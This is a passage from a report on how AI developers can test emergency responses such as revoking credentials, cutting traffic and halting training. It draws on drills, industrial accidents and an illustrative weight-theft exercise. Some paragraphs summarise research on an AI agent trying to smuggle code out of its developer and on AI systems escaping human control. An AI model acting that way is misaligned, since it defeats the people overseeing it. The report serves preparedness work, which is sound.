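With c = 70%, an illustrative and perhaps generous value, 59 passes give a limit of 33% and 299 give 31%. More drills of the same type cannot bring it below 30%. The developer would do better to use the next drill to test a situation that the earlier ones left out, such as a theft by an employee, than to repeat a familiar scenario.

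Somebody also has to judge whether the team passed. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and its way of recognising a correct answer could be trusted. A similar doubt can arise in a drill, because the judge may be a colleague of the people taking part.

Drill results also go out of date as staff leave, engineers rebuild networks, and companies rewrite their policies. Anthropic's written promise to hold exercises lasted about sixteen months. Quarterly drills over that time would have come to about five, and even if every one had succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 45%. A company could hold drills every week to get more results, but they would be less independent, because it would be testing the same people on the same systems while they still remembered the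 last drill.

People also learn from being tested, unlike software. A team may be better at its tenth drill than at its first, so the early results could understate its present ability, though it may have become better only at drills. The studies of conservative inference concern software, and nobody seems to have checked whether their results apply to human teams.

### Failures and repairs

A failed drill usually moves the estimate much further than a passed one. Someone who began with a uniform prior and has seen four passes has a mean estimate of 17% for p. A fifth pass lowers that to 14%, while a failure raises it to 29%. The failure also reveals a specific fault that staff can fix, such as an executive whom nobody could reach. A pass shows only that any faults did not appear in that drill.

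The first few drills are likely to reveal the worst faults, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input was 11% after the second repair and 0.26% after the third. Three more repairs reduced it only to 0.08%. If emergency procedures behave similarly, a company that has never held a drill has a lot to gain from holding one, even though passing it once would prove almost nothing.

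Four passes recorded before a repair apply to the old procedure, and the new one may be worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the system for a long time without trouble. Suppose a company responds to the unreachable executive by letting either of two people disconnect the data centre. In the next emergency, each may assume that the other has already done it. The count of passes should therefore restart from zero after any repair that changes who does what, although a corrected phone number probably needs only a test call.

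Safety-critical work commonly requires testers to remove every fault they find, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) observe in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Salako and Muhammad find that, after such a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to treat the system as brand new. For the tester who needed 4,602 clean demands, keeping one failure in the record raises the total to 9,229. If the failure came on the tenth demand, a tester who simply restarted would stop after 4,612.

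The same arithmetic applies to drills. Suppose a team fails its first drill, repairs the procedure and then passes four in a row. Counting only the four passes gives an average estimate of 17% for the chance of failure. Including the first drill raises it to 29%, and the team would need nine passes after the failure to bring it down to 17%. Even counting the failure can give too low an estimate if the repair made the procedure worse. A developer that reports four clean drills should also say how many it failed before them and what it changed.

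## How can the technical steps be tested without an emergency?

Quarterly drills take many years to show that a whole emergency response is reliable, but a company can test many of the technical steps much more often. A script that revokes an employee's network access takes seconds to run, and staff can run it on any working day. Engineers have long tested standby equipment, and some of their most useful lessons come from tests that passed while the equipment was broken.

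### Proof tests and coverage

If hidden faults appear at an average rate of λ a year, and staff find and repair them all in a proof test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{avg} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a fault that appears between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The approximation works only while λT is small. At one fault every ten years and one test every ten years it gives 50%, when the exact figure is 37%.

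Real tests miss things. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, point out that a perfect test would reproduce the conditions of a real demand, reveal every hidden fault, introduce no new ones, and lead to repairs that left the equipment as good as new. Test coverage, C, is the share of hidden faults that a test would reveal. The others remain until a real demand exposes them or somebody overhauls the equipment, which may not happen during its whole service life, L. The average becomes

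$$\mathrm{PFD}_{avg} \approx \frac{C\lambda T}{2} + \frac{(1-C)\lambda L}{2}$$

An illustrative safeguard develops a hidden fault once in twenty years (λ = 0.05) and has a yearly test with 80% coverage and a service life of ten years. The first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.05, for a total of 0.07. The 20% of faults that the test never reveals therefore account for more than two-thirds of the risk. Testing every month would lower the total only to 0.052, while raising the yearly test's coverage to 95% would lower it to 0.036.

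A procedure that nobody has ever run needs one thorough test before this arithmetic applies to it.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives several reasons why tests can miss faults. A test would destroy some parts, such as canisters of powder that suppress explosions. Staff can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or can't test them without exposing workers to toxic or pressurised material. Sometimes the test method is too weak to reveal every fault.

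The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found a weakness in how BP's Texas City refinery tested an alarm meant to warn of an overfilled unit. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod, although the manufacturer had recommended raising the liquid. On the day of the refinery's 2005 explosion, the liquid rose but the alarm did not sound, probably because the float had a defect that the rod had concealed.

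A better test may be too expensive or risky to run often. Closing a shutdown valve completely, for example, usually means stopping part or all of the plant. Between full tests, some operators therefore move the valve 15% or 20% of the way, which is enough to find out whether it is stuck. Rausand and Lundteigen note that a plant can add these partial tests to its existing full tests to improve safety, or use them to justify fewer full tests, which saves money and leaves the failure probability unchanged.

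### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. The accident killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and the well flowed for 87 days, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves for closing the well, sat on the seabed below the rig. One of the valves, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. An automatic system called the deadman was designed to close this ram if the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure all failed.

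The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either could close the ram alone. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported in 2014 that both had hidden faults. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably gave a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod then ran on its own battery while it monitored the hydraulic pressure, and the battery went flat before the accident. In the yellow pod, the valve that operated the ram was miswired. Two electrical coils should have opened it together, but the miswiring made their magnetic fields cancel out.

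The yellow pod probably worked anyway because of another fault. A second battery, for one of the two coils, was too weak to work in cold water, so the other coil opened the valve unopposed. The ram closed, but the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades, so the ram punctured the pipe without cutting it off. The crew had sealed the well minutes earlier with another part of the preventer, but after the puncture the well started flowing again.

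The board calls this the most likely sequence, though it contradicts the findings of earlier investigations. If the board is right, the wiring faults did not cause the spill, because a correctly wired deadman would have closed on the same bent pipe. But the faults show how badly a safeguard can deteriorate without anyone noticing. In 2003, a study for the US offshore regulator warned that the first sign of a fault in a deadman would be its failure to work when needed. In 2010, neither regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test one.

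Both changed after the accident, but the board thought that the new tests could still miss these faults. In the industry's version, the crew removes power and hydraulic pressure and checks that the deadman sequence runs. With fresh batteries, the Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed this test, because one working pod is enough to run the sequence. Passing a test of the whole system shows only that at least one pod works, but the rig's owner may be claiming credit for two.

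The manufacturer's factory test was much better. It covered all four control modules, two in each pod, one at a time. The tester removed power first and hydraulic pressure second, then repeated the test in the opposite order. Each time, the module had to do nothing after the first loss and respond within 15 seconds of the second. The faulty blue pod would have failed this test by reacting too early.

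Even testing the right part can mislead. After the accident, investigators triggered the yellow pod's deadman three times, and the ram closed every time. It hesitated the first time, apparently until the weak battery died, and closed on the later attempts because the battery was dead. In other tests, a switch on the equipment powered both coils when investigators thought it was powering one, and vice versa. As a result, earlier published reports concluded that the miswired valve worked. Rausand and Lundteigen estimate coverage by multiplying the chance that a test can expose a fault by the chance that its result can be trusted, and the yellow pod's tests had problems with both.

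### Restoring from a backup

Backups are standby safeguards too, and companies often check only that backups are being made. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had several kinds of backup in early 2017. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how nearly all of them failed on one night.

That evening, the main database was under heavy load from spam and from an accidental attempt to delete an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. The standby database fell behind and stopped updating. To restart it, engineers had to erase its files and copy everything from the main database again, but the copying program seemed to hang. It was waiting for the main database and showed no message, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. At about 23:30 an engineer decided to erase the standby's files once more and ran the command on the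 main database by mistake. By the time the engineer stopped it, about 300 GB of data had gone.

GitLab staff looked for the daily backups and found an empty storage folder. The backup program was a different major version from the database, so it stopped with an error instead of making a copy. It sent error notices by email, but the receiving server rejected them because GitLab hadn't set up the required authentication. GitLab had also left its cloud provider's disk snapshots off for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. The standby was useless because the engineers had just erased it.

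GitLab recovered with a snapshot that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for an unrelated experiment. Copying it back took around 18 hours because it was stored on cheap, slow disks. The company lost what users had entered after the snapshot, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, but users' stored code survived.

These faults had little in common technically, but they all arose because nobody was responsible for testing a restore and each method made the others seem less urgent. If someone had tried to restore the daily backup onto a spare machine, they would have found the empty folder within minutes. Timing a restore from the snapshots would have exposed the slow disks. GitLab later began work on automated restore tests and decided to make someone responsible for protecting the data.

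### Breaking things on purpose

Some internet companies deliberately cause failures in their own systems while customers are using them, a method called fault injection. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by a team at the video service Netflix, describes a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines. Because these shutdowns happen all the time, Netflix's engineers design services to survive them. In larger exercises, the company simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud.

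Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain that Netflix's engineers trusted their fallbacks less than the normal code because the fallbacks ran less often. Their example is the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching. An experiment makes every request to this service fail for 1% of users and compares them with another, unaffected 1%. If both groups can start videos equally well, the fallback works. A team of one to four engineers built the platform in about three years, so a large AI developer could probably build something similar.

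Netflix limits the damage its experiments on the live system can do. They run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are around to fix problems, and stop automatically if too many customers are affected. Together they can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region, and none runs while engineers are moving traffic out of a region in trouble. These limits make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a fallback that breaks only under heavy weekend traffic could pass every time. Even so, Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* that maximum confidence requires testing on the live system.

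Google's disaster tests are bigger and rarer. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates the programme to 2006, and the later *Weathering the Unexpected* describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters. The testers switched off a data centre and, because the imagined earthquake was so close, disconnected the headquarters as well. Some teams had tried to keep their services running by moving them to their own workstations, but this failed when the headquarters was disconnected. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Staff in other offices needed to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting the alerts depended on a system that the simulated earthquake had affected.

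Dependencies like these rarely appear when each team tests its own service, which is a good reason to hold a large test occasionally. But Google's tests occupy hundreds of staff for several days and have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google excuses services that it already knows would fail, but counts them as having failed, and no service passes without taking the test. The same rule would suit safety cases well.

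### Four steps at an AI developer

AI developers have published very little about how they test the technical steps of an emergency response, so a plan for testing them has to borrow from other industries. Still, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among security priorities for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important.

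The table suggests, by analogy with the cases above, how a developer could test four of the steps.

| Step | Live | On a smaller copy | Only by analysis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | A random sample of real accounts and keys | All credentials at once, including the administrators' own | Whether the list of credentials is complete | Interrupted work, and a lockout if restoring access fails |
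| Cutting outbound traffic | One group of machines, then a research cluster during maintenance | Each barrier separately, then all of them together | Whether the barriers cover every connection | Lost computing time, or an outage for customers |
| Withdrawing a model from service | A small share of users, then one region | A complete switch under simulated traffic | Copies hosted by partners, and what contracts allow | Worse answers for some users, and spare computers |
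| Stopping and resuming training | A short halt of the real run | A halt of several weeks | Whether a run could resume after a year of changes to software and staff | Idle chips |

Revoking credentials is easy to test, but the test's coverage may be lower than it seems. Rausand and Lundteigen estimate coverage by listing the ways a safeguard can fail, multiplying each one's share of failures by the chance that the test detects it, and adding the results. Suppose half of all failures come from a broken script, a fifth from staff who lack permission to run it, and three-tenths from credentials missing from the company's list. If a test detects 90% of the first two kinds and 10% of the last, its coverage is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.03, or 66%. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, the probability of failure rises from 7% to about 10%. Running the script more often would barely help,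 because it only revokes credentials on the list. The developer would do better to search its systems for credentials that nobody recorded.

Testing the whole company's credentials at once is riskier. If the tool that restores access also requires a login, the staff who could undo the test may be locked out. That is a good reason to run the test on a copy first and to keep an emergency account that it doesn't affect.

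Cutting outbound traffic is harder to test because the machines that hold a model's weights may also be serving customers, so a complete cut would cause an outage. A research cluster has no customers, so a developer could disconnect it during planned maintenance, send harmless test data from inside, and confirm that it doesn't arrive. If two barriers are meant to block the same connection, staff should test each with the other open. Otherwise a failed barrier could go unnoticed, like the blue pod. Staff also need to check that alarms, logs and the response team's messages still work after the cut.

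Withdrawing a model is probably the easiest step to test live, since developers replace models anyway and can move users to an older one gradually. A trial on 1% of users won't show whether the developer has enough computers to run the older model for everyone, so a test at full load is also needed.

Training runs already stop and restart when hardware fails. Engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model and its training state, and resume from the latest one. This tests much of the process for resuming a run but little of the process for stopping one deliberately. Software that automatically restarts a run after a crash may also restart one that someone stopped on purpose, so a useful test is to order a stop and check an hour later that the chips are still idle.

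At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, idling 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or almost $7 million a week, so a developer will have to test long halts on a small run. Engineers could stop the run for a month, update the software as usual, resume, and compare the results with those of an identical run that never stopped. These tests don't show whether an executive would order a halt, so that has to be tested in exercises with people.

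### When the test does the damage

The Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of a safety system. On April 26, 1986, just before a maintenance shutdown, staff were checking whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power pumps as it slowed down. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* attributes the accident to a dangerous reactor design, operators who didn't know the test could make the reactor explode, and breaches of operating procedures.

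Staff tried and failed to bring the reactor up to the power required for the test, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, and settled for 200 megawatts of heat, about 6% of full power. They had also disabled an automatic shutdown so that they could repeat the test. Disabling it probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds, according to the same chronology, although early accounts called it the fatal error.

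The test's part in the accident is disputed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the test had no influence on the accident and needed no special operating conditions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right that the reactor's design mattered more than the experiment. Either way, the staff continued the test after the plant had left the planned conditions. Anyone testing a safeguard should write down the required starting conditions in advance and cancel the test if they can't reach them.

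In Hawaii, an attempt to make a drill realistic led to a false missile alert. On January 13, 2018, a night supervisor at the state's emergency agency had already run one missile drill without trouble and decided to run another, without warning, as the day shift took over. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency used surprise drills to simulate an emergency better. KPBS (2018) reported that the recorded message that started this drill included the words "This is not a drill". An employee then sent a real alert telling people across the state to seek shelter.

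The FCC was at first unsure whether the employee had really mistaken the drill for an attack, but it accepted in its final report that he had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC also found that the two shift supervisors had misunderstood each other, which left the drill without enough supervision. Next TV reported that the state had no plan for correcting a false alert. The state agency took 13 minutes to post a first correction on social media, and the confusion lasted 38 minutes.

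An AI developer could make a similar mistake if a surprise drill on stolen weights led a conscientious engineer to cut off every customer or report a theft to the government. The timing of a drill can be a surprise even if every message is clearly labelled as part of a drill. The software should also require a second person to confirm any action that would reach customers or outside agencies, and the company should test how to reverse that action before the drill. At Google, a technical team reviews each test, every test must have a plan for undoing it, and staff in a command centre monitor all the tests in progress. Google may first try a new test on an isolated copy of the system, though such copies sometimes differ too much from the real system to give a realistic result.

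The risk of harm also affects how often to test. Suppose that a test causes expected harm h, measured as a fraction of the harm from an emergency in which the safeguard fails, and that emergencies come at a rate of d a year. If the test finds every fault, testing every T years leads to a total expected harm per year of about

$$\frac{h}{T} + \frac{d\lambda T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } T = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{d\lambda}}$$

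If we assume, for illustration, that λ = 0.05, h = 0.001 and an emergency happens once every ten years, the best interval between tests is a little under eight months. For a test that does a hundredth of that harm, it is about three weeks. Small tests usually cover less, though, so a developer might revoke a few credentials every few weeks and still disconnect a whole cluster once or twice a year.

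## How can people and decisions be rehearsed?

Technical tests leave out the people who decide when to use the equipment. A script can cut off a thief in seconds, but only after managers agree that there is one. Companies and governments rehearse such decisions in exercises, which range from a conversation around a table to a simulated disaster involving several agencies. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards agency NIST, reserves the word "test" for equipment and uses "exercise" for a simulated emergency that checks whether a plan works.

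### Types of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads a discussion and might ask who can disconnect the data centre if the chief executive is unreachable. If the head of security and the head of engineering each name the other, the company has found a serious fault in one afternoon, at almost no cost.

In a tabletop exercise, a participant can say "I would call the network team" in two seconds, and the discussion continues as if the call had worked. The exercise can therefore show that a plan has a gap, but not how long a step takes or whether anyone can carry it out. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) guidance on dam emergencies describes tabletop exercises as low in stress, with little attention to real time. The UK government also lists a tougher kind of discussion, the stress test, which challenges the assumptions behind a plan. In a stress test of a theft response, the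 facilitator might announce that the thief is reading the company's internal messages.

In a functional exercise, people carry out their emergency roles in real time while the event is simulated. The security lead, for example, has to find the network team's number, call it and wait for an answer. Participants have few chances to stop and talk, so the exercise reveals delays and misunderstandings that would not show up in a discussion. It also takes more work to prepare. The Corps of Engineers holds a tabletop exercise every year and a functional one every four years.

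A full-scale exercise adds real equipment and outside bodies. An AI developer would actually disconnect a cluster, its cloud provider would take part, and a government duty officer would receive the call. This is the best way to find out whether two organisations' plans fit together, but it costs the most and can do real damage, so a company will rarely repeat it. A drill, such as phoning every deputy at three in the morning, is at the other extreme. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one function in one organisation.

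Any of these exercises can be unannounced. A surprise exercise shows whether whoever is on duty can start the response, which an announced one can't. But it tests only one shift and can cause a false alarm, as one did in Hawaii.

A tabletop exercise mostly checks whether a plan is complete, while functional and full-scale exercises check whether people can carry it out. None of them provides much evidence about whether the response would reduce the harm unless the planners also simulate what the thief does in the meantime.

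### Objectives, scripts and evaluators

American emergency agencies share a common method for planning exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). Planners choose objectives first, then write a scenario to suit them. The objectives should be specific and measurable, such as "disconnect the cluster within 15 minutes of the order" rather than "improve coordination".

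The planners then write a master scenario events list, a timetable of the messages that participants will receive. Each message is called an inject, and the list usually records who delivers it and what participants should do in response. Controllers deliver the injects and keep the exercise safe. Evaluators take notes, using guides that set out in advance what to look for.

As soon as the exercise ends, participants discuss what happened. The evaluators later write an after-action report, with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. Under the programme, these actions are held to the same standard as objectives, and the organisation should track them until they are done. A useful corrective action would be "by 30 November, the chief executive gives two named deputies written authority to disconnect the cluster".

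Grance and colleagues' twenty-year-old guide is still a practical place to start because it includes sample scenarios, injects and reports. NIST's newer advice, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is more general and connects incident response to managing cybersecurity risk as a whole. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations*, periodic tabletop exercises are one way to follow the new advice. NIST moved the practical details to a website because they change too often for a fixed document.

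How often to hold exercises also depends on how often the organisation changes. Grance and colleagues recommend holding them periodically and after an organisation changes its structure or plan. US federal agencies must exercise or test their incident response at least once a year. That is probably not enough for an AI developer whose staff and networks change more often.

### A weight-theft exercise, hour by hour

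The following exercise, including all its times, amounts and results, is illustrative. A developer's most capable model takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At 19:00 on a Tuesday, an imaginary intruder with an engineer's stolen password starts copying it at 100 gigabytes an hour, so the copy will finish at 15:00 on Wednesday. Staff know that an exercise will take place this month, but not when.

To check detection, a test team sends harmless random data out of the real network overnight, by the same route and at the same speed. A controller sits with the night shift, ready to explain what the data is before anyone cuts off customers. At 09:00 the team stops the transfer, and the exercise continues on a copy of the network with every message labelled as an exercise.

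**09:00, an ambiguous alert.** The monitoring system has missed the transfer, so the controllers supply an alert for heavy outgoing traffic from a machine that serves customers. The traffic could be innocent, because the company began moving its backups to a new supplier on Monday. The analyst on duty phones the supplier, gets no answer, and escalates at 09:25.

At 09:25, the exercise tests what happens when a decision-maker is missing. The plan allows only the chief executive to disconnect the cluster, but for the exercise the controllers have said she is on a flight. She watches from the back of the room under orders not to help. Her deputy thinks he needs the general counsel's approval, but the general counsel disagrees, and they don't settle the question until 10:35.

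At 10:35, the deputy has to decide whether to disconnect the cluster, which would stop the model for all its customers, including a hospital group that uses it to summarise patient notes. An actor playing the hospital's account manager phones to plead for another hour. Somebody suggests slowing the outgoing traffic instead. The deputy asks how long the copy has left to run, and orders the cut at 11:00. Engineers close the first route at 11:15, but the controllers then report that the intruder has switched to a connection used for software updates, which the engineers close at 11:50.

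At 12:40, the head of policy calls an actor playing a government duty officer to give notice of the theft. The officer asks what the thief has, what the model can do, and who else knows. A good answer separates what the company has confirmed from what it suspects. The legal deadlines are of little help here, because other developers might need a warning that afternoon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

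At 14:00, the sales director asks the team to restore service because the traffic has stopped. One of the intruder's passwords still works, so the team refuses to reconnect until it has revoked that password. The exercise ends at 15:00.

The planners wrote the pass criteria on this scoring sheet beforehand. The results are illustrative too.

| Step | Clock starts | Pass if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
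| Detect the transfer | 19:00, copying begins | Alert reaches a person within 1 hour | Fail: no alert in 14 hours |
| Escalate | 09:00, alert arrives | Within 30 minutes | Pass: 25 minutes |
| Find someone with authority | 09:25, escalation | Within 15 minutes | Fail: 70 minutes |
| Decide | 10:35, authority settled | Within 30 minutes, with reasons recorded | Pass: 25 minutes |
| Cut every route | 11:00, order given | Within 15 minutes | Fail: 50 minutes |
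| Notify government | 11:00, order given | Accurate first report within 2 hours | Pass: 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Hold | 14:00, request to reconnect | No reconnection while a stolen password works | Pass: refused |

The team passed four of the seven steps, but a score of 57% would mean very little because the steps depend on each other and the intruder needs only one to go badly. The share of the model that was copied is a more useful measure. By 11:50 the intruder had copied 1,683 gigabytes, or 84%.

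This number can also be used to decide which fault to fix first. If the company had found a decision-maker and closed both routes within the time limits, it would have stopped the copying 90 minutes earlier, at 77%. If the alert had come within an hour of the start and the response had been just as slow, the intruder would have got 19%. The confusion over authority was the most embarrassing fault and would probably dominate the discussion afterwards, but the missed alert did much more damage, and an exercise that began with the alert would not have revealed that fault.

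### Planting a dangerous evaluation result

A halt to training needs a different exercise, because the main difficulty is getting people to act on an unwelcome finding. Suppose a developer is still finishing training a model that it plans to launch in twelve days. The exercise planners insert a false evaluation result showing that the model has crossed the company's capability threshold for cyberattacks. They then watch whether the result reaches someone who can stop the training, and whether that person does so.

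The planners can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, to choose what could go wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that tries to smuggle code out of the company that built it. The analyst lists the harms to avoid, draws a diagram of who controls what, and asks how each command could be unsafe. People might fail to give the command, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. The analyst then works out why each of these might happen.

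In one of Mylius's scenarios, which fits the launch well, staff detect the agent's attempt but delay shutting it down because of competitive pressure. They may believe that extra monitoring will be enough, security staff may lack the authority to overrule research leaders, and managers may underestimate the damage compared with the cost of delay. Each of these can become an inject. For example, a product manager could propose launching on time with extra monitoring, or a rival could announce a similar model that afternoon.

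The planted result has to be believable to test whether an analyst would report it, but a believable false alarm is dangerous, so the exercise could have two stages. In the first, the analysts see what looks like an ordinary result. Staff know that the company sometimes plants results, just as many companies send their employees fake phishing emails. Each planted file carries a hidden serial number, and an outside reviewer holds a sealed list of those numbers, which prevents the company from later claiming that a real finding was only a drill. Two controllers follow every message and reveal the exercise before anybody can alert the government or delete anything.

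In the second stage, the executives know the finding is false, but they have to order a real halt. Stopping 20,000 chips for two hours would cost $80,000 at the illustrative price used earlier. This is a small sum for a large developer, but someone still has to approve it and explain it to the researchers.

The planners should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. Analysts might have one working day to report the result, with at most two repeat runs, which the planners have also falsified. Without a limit, the analysts could repeat the evaluation until it gave a lower score. The executives might have 24 hours to decide, using the threshold as it stood before the exercise. The chips should be idle within an hour of the order and still idle an hour later, and someone should withdraw the launch date in writing until the company has met its conditions for resuming. In another exercise,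 the planners should plant a result just below the threshold, because a team that stops training for every worrying number would pass the first exercise without showing any judgement.

If a company plants alarming results too often, busy analysts may start to assume that each new one is fake. If a real one comes along every two years, only one alarm in nine is real when the company plants four a year, compared with one in three when it plants one a year (illustrative figures). The company needs a firm rule that staff treat every finding as real until a controller confirms otherwise. Even then, the exercise can't show that executives would give up a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because in the second stage they know they will get the launch back.

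### Proposals for AI, and what people have tried

Researchers who study AI emergencies mostly agree that people should practise for them. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write well-defined procedures for escalating a warning and hold regular training exercises to check that these work. Gekker and colleagues proposed tabletop and operational exercises on the theft of a model. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular drills for the US government, and Zhang and colleagues recommended regular tabletop simulations in China.

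Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call for emergency response plans that are broad and easy to carry out. They also warn that, without a usable definition of loss of control, people may raise the alarm over lesser events. An exercise could test for this by including a scenario that calls for no drastic action.

Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that resists, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures that people have to authorise. Engineers can test a circuit-breaker by triggering it repeatedly on a test system, but testing a decision to shut down part of a national network requires an exercise with the officials who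 would make it. Gruetzemacher doesn't report any such exercise in his framework.

Most of the exercises that researchers have described publicly put government officials, or people playing them, in charge. RAND has run several. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants in four sessions acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, used a related series of exercises to propose playbooks and better biological surveillance. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer and later added signs of foreign interference.

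*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative paper for a developer. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. In the second half, a similar model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so pressure on the original developer no longer helped much.

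The debate over what counted as a crisis matches the gap that Somani and colleagues identified a year earlier. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since two researchers worked on both reports and may have designed the scenario with that gap in mind. Shamir and colleagues also ran discussions, so their findings cover what officials argued over, not how quickly a government can act.

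Mylius suggests that developers share the scenarios from their hazard analyses with governments, which could use them in tabletop exercises. He demonstrates the analysis but does not report an exercise based on it. The labor required need not be an obstacle. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

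These proposals for developers remain largely untried in public. The published exercises show that officials will take part in AI scenarios and that the discussions reveal gaps, but a developer can't use them as evidence that its own staff would stop a theft or a training run.

### Do exercises improve real responses?

Hospitals have studied exercises more than most organisations, but their evidence is still rather weak. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) found 21 studies that met its criteria. Most had serious design weaknesses, and they measured different outcomes in different ways. The review concluded that drills helped staff learn procedures and find problems with communication and patient movement. These benefits are useful, but they do not show that hospitals would treat more patients successfully in a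 real disaster.

A broader review by Skryabina and colleagues (2017), *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, found a similar pattern. Participants tended to finish exercises with more knowledge and confidence, and organisations found gaps in their plans. It was much less clear whether the organisations then closed those gaps. Confidence alone is a poor measure, since an easy exercise can raise it without making anyone more capable.

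Better evidence is hard to get because large emergencies are rare and no two are alike. Cardiac arrests are common enough for a proper comparison. *Simulation-Based Education Improves Quality of Care During Cardiac Arrest Team Responses at an Academic Teaching Hospital* (Wayne et al., 2008) used the records of real arrests. Teams led by doctors who had trained on a simulator followed the treatment guidelines 68% of the time, against 44% for teams led by doctors with traditional training. The doctors were not assigned at random, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result is good evidence that practice can carry over to real emergencies when the task is well defined and the simulator resembles it. Revoking passwords after a theft is probably that sort of task, but deciding whether to delay a product launch is not.

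In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise on pandemic influenza. Public Health England's report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients to make room. In the spring of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals did discharge many patients into care homes, some without testing them for the virus.

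After Cygnus, civil servants drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which the government drew on when it wrote the Coronavirus Act in 2020. But when COVID-19 arrived, the government had fully acted on fewer than half of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that Britain had failed to learn enough from its exercises and had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

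Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely, so nobody practised stopping a new disease with testing and contact tracing. A smaller exercise earlier that year, on the coronavirus that causes MERS, had raised those subjects but had less influence on national plans.

The United States ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, with federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The New York Times obtained the draft report and described its findings in March 2020. During the exercise, federal agencies were confused about who was in charge, states struggled to request supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself, problems that all recurred within months.

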